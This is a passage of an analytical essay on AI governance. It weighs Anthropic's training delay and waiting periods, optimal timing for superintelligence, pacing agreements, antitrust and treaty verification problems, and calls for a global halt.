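| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
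| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay happens once, and Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks and use them in the January run. The resulting model should be better than the one they would have begun in November. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every new model, and any time lost on one also postpones the next.

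Even so, a 14-day wait sets a company back by much less than 14 days of research. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company does in 14 days with the old model what would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses only 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven days. Gould and Bostock also attribute their results to research continuing with a model only slightly behind the newest.

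This also explains why a simpler estimate is more than twice the takeoff model's. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of models before people lose control, each with a 14-day wait, for a total of 84 days. He deliberately treats each wait as if all progress stopped, to show that the promise is inadequate even on generous assumptions.

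The waiting period would restrain AI improvement less than Amodei's comparison to a nuclear reactor's control rod suggests. Control rods absorb neutrons, so each fission sets off fewer further fissions, and enough rods will stop the reaction. A waiting period makes each round of AI improvement take longer without reducing the number of improvements that follow from it, so the process still grows, but more slowly. A limit on the research itself, such as a cap on the computing power a company can use for it, would be closer to a control rod.

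Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing it with the gap between competitors, while Lifland was comparing it with the time until dangerous AI arrives. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by six weeks, it could use up half of a three-month lead. If it sets them back by only two or three days, Anthropic keeps almost all of its lead in AI research, though it may still lose six weeks of sales.

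The delay is still useful despite the small estimate, because Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Better security before a model exists is valuable even if the model arrives almost on schedule. But the measures gain far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days per day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would require waiting almost six months after every new model.

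All these figures depend on one group's model, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions. His estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that companies adopt it in January 2027 and apply it to every small improvement. If the wait applied only to large jumps, a company could advance in small steps and rarely wait.

### When a delay is worth most

A project with only a few months to spend has to decide when to spend them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive matter. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, because medicine would then keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

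On those assumptions, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching, unless the risk of a fatal disaster is above 97 percent (1 minus 40/1,400). The threshold is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

People can also launch later, once the system is safer. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom calculates that the best wait is then 8.1 months. Waiting a full year would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have lived to see a successful launch if there had been no delay, so about 2 percent of people would miss it. The benefit of waiting is slightly larger than this loss at first, but it shrinks as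 the risk falls, and the two balance when the risk reaches about 18.6 percent.

If safety research halved the risk each year, the best wait would be 2.6 years, and the risk would fall to about 3 percent. If the research made no progress, waiting would not reduce the risk.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent falls to about 14 percent after 3.6 months and to about 10.5 percent a year later, which is the best time to launch in his model. Waiting another year would remove only about half a percentage point. He therefore favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before full deployment.

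By this reasoning, Anthropic's wait after training is better timed than its delay before training. The delay has a different justification, which is that a company has good reason not to train a model it isn't ready to protect from theft. Saving the whole lead for the end is also risky when AI is speeding up AI research, because the best moment to pause may last only a few weeks and a company might recognize it too late.

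The paper's largest limitation is that it counts only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If those generations count, ordinary deaths during a delay weigh much less against the risk of extinction, and waiting makes sense as long as research is reducing that risk, unless some other danger is growing faster. Bostrom left that analysis for later and says his results don't by themselves imply a policy. He notes that even among the living, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

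### How an agreement makes more time available

A careful project that wants to remain first can pause only until its nearest rival catches up. If that rival pauses too, both can pause until the next rival catches up. The table applies this to Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers.

| Who slows down | Who catches up first | Time available | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US company | Another US company | Rarely more than a few months | Lost sales and investors |
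| All the leading US companies | Chinese developers | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Antitrust law, or slow legislation |
| The United States and China | Smaller countries or secret projects | Possibly years | Checking that both sides comply |

An agreement to slow down can therefore bring many of the benefits of a lead, and it can achieve more than any one company's lead. In the 2013 race model, fewer teams and less enmity also reduce the risk, so it helps if rivals merge, step aside for each other or share the profits.

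Amodei's plan of September 2026, which he calls pacing, is to slow AI down enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. Its three steps roughly match the rows of the table. Each company would first accept embedded evaluators, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

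*The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that the leaders of rival companies supported the idea, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly and Demis Hassabis more cautiously, while the White House pushed back. Agreeing to slow down is easy, but the companies would also have to choose what to limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that scored below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other limits would. Pachocki points out that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements made after pretraining.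 Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

Amodei would let a government agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether safety has improved enough, but inspectors can at least count chips. A cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, which a limit on training runs alone would not.

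### What stops companies from agreeing

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because that usually hurts customers. A joint promise to train weaker models looks similar, even if its purpose is safety. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support.

Even the possibility of an antitrust case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that companies would need to agree on a joint limit. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. It also wouldn't be much of an obstacle if Congress set the limit, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

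Amodei's November essay proposes such a law, which would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and provide broader powers to pace development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, and also agrees that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with the law.

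*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) explains why a law matters more than a promise. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator invited in by a company can report that the company broke its limit but can't make it stop.

Lotz writes that states have led AI regulation so far, though calls for new restrictions are growing as Washington prepares for a shift in power. Even a quickly passed federal law might come too late.

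Suppose Congress passed a law like Amodei's in January 2027 that took effect in January 2028, giving companies a year to prepare. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, the law would take effect too late to slow this transition as intended.

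Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, looks for ways to slow AI development that could work within six to 12 months, such as persuading the companies to slow down without government involvement or seeking a law or executive order in California. He would turn to Congress or the president mainly if an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack changed what was politically possible. Officials who expect AGI later than he does can still draft the rules now, so that they don't have to write them in the weeks after a disaster.

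### Why an AI treaty is worth more and harder to check

Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a treaty on AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control but more valuable. A few months' lead in AI might let one state disarm all the others, and a rushed project could cause a disaster that harms every country, including its own.

The same features make cheating more tempting. If a state with 1,000 warheads hides another 50, its rival can still retaliate, so inspectors don't need to find every warhead. But if two countries agree to stop developing AI and one secretly continues at full speed for a year, it gains a one-year lead, which is at least as long as the lead Amodei thinks US companies have over China. AI research also doesn't require test explosions that other countries could detect, and people can copy a finished model in hours.

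A treaty could still make cheating much less rewarding even if inspectors caught only the largest secret data centers. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate how computing power affects research, a hidden project with a quarter of the leader's former computing power would work at half speed with human researchers, so a year of cheating would gain it six months of progress. If AI did all the labor, the project would work at a quarter speed and gain three months. But both countries would have to keep monitoring improvements in algorithms and chips, because each one lets a smaller data center do the same work.

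Diplomats are still far from this. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

A hotline could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it may make each side a little less afraid of the other. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either side inspect the other's data centers. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while the two governments talk. The restrictions preserve the US lead and might give China a reason to bargain, but they might also convince China's leaders that the United States wants an agreement only to stay ahead.

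### The case for stopping everywhere

MIRI thinks pacing is far too weak. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it and on research into better algorithms. MIRI's argument differs from Amodei's in three places:

1. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so it hardly matters who builds it.
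2. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, so a few months of lead are worth very little.
3. Amodei would slow the leading companies first. MIRI wants a ban that covers every country, because one developer anywhere could cause the disaster.

The ban has to include research because better algorithms would eventually let people build the same system with computers too small for inspectors to notice. Including research makes the ban much more intrusive than a limit on data centers, since researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

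The AI Futures Project takes a position between the two. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lifland would start with a pause in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too large to give up. But he also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A person who shares MIRI's view of the danger should want a ban even if one is unlikely, but someone who thinks good safety work could cut the risk to 1 percent within two years has much less reason to demand one.

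Some people also worry that a halt might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a boom in investment, and that a pause would scare investors away for a long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the risk of a permanent halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about AI forever if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. That seems right, but her argument is less convincing about a long halt. Investors might stay away for a decade, which would matter a great deal to people who are now old or ill.

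### Whether slowing down helps less careful rivals

The most common objection is that a careful project that slows down lets someone worse win the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example in which things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds the decisive system quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else does. In that case, stopping alone looks like a bad bet for Anthropic.

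That example assumes that Anthropic will win if it continues. Suppose that stopping might lead to a general halt, after which things go well 95 percent of the time. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, stopping would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 57 percent chance of causing the halt. If Anthropic had only a 25 percent chance of winning, the chance of a good outcome without a halt would be 65 percent (0.25 × 80 plus 0.75 × 60), and stopping would need only a 14 percent chance of causing one. A careful company therefore gives up less by stopping when it is less likely to win.

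Häggström would reject the bet because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world has a duty to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. This is a moral claim, so a better estimate of who will win the race would not refute it.

A company can slow down without quitting the race. If it has a four-month lead, and has measured that lead correctly, it can pause for three months and still be ahead. It may even be able to pause for longer than its lead, because rivals who copy it have less to copy once it stops. In an earlier example, the leader was ten points, or five months, ahead, and each month the rival gained one point from its own research and a tenth of the gap by copying. If the leader stops, the rival gains two points in the first month but less in each later month, so it takes almost seven months to catch up.

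Governments can lengthen the pause too. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That answers the objection to a delay of months, but Lifland is right that the United States would need China's cooperation for a delay of years.

### Whether people would waste the extra time

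Another objection is that a pause achieves nothing if nobody knows how to use it. This was Amodei's reason for opposing a slowdown in 2023. Bostrom's model supports the objection, since the best length of wait depends heavily on how quickly research reduces the risk. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when another pause would help more. Badly designed rules may produce paperwork instead of safety. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance in one dangerous jump when the pause ends.

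These are reasons to plan a pause carefully, and Anthropic's case shows what a plan can include. The company named the work it wanted to finish, moved people to do it, and set a date to review the results. But Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied in January, at a time when it will be eager to start training. A company can make its pause harder to waste by agreeing on five things with an outside evaluator before it begins:

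- **The result it is waiting for.** For example, three outside teams each spend two weeks trying to steal the model's weights, and all of them fail.
- **The work that needs the delay.** This should be mostly sequential work, because extra staff can speed up the rest.
- **The people who will do it.** The company should name them and say how long they will stay.
- **The use of the idle computers.** If they run capabilities experiments, the company will lose less time than it appears to. If they run safety experiments, it may gain more than the calendar suggests.
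- **The reason to stop early.** A company with a three-month lead might check its rivals every two weeks and resume training if the lead fell below one month. It should also say what it would do if the safety work were still unfinished.
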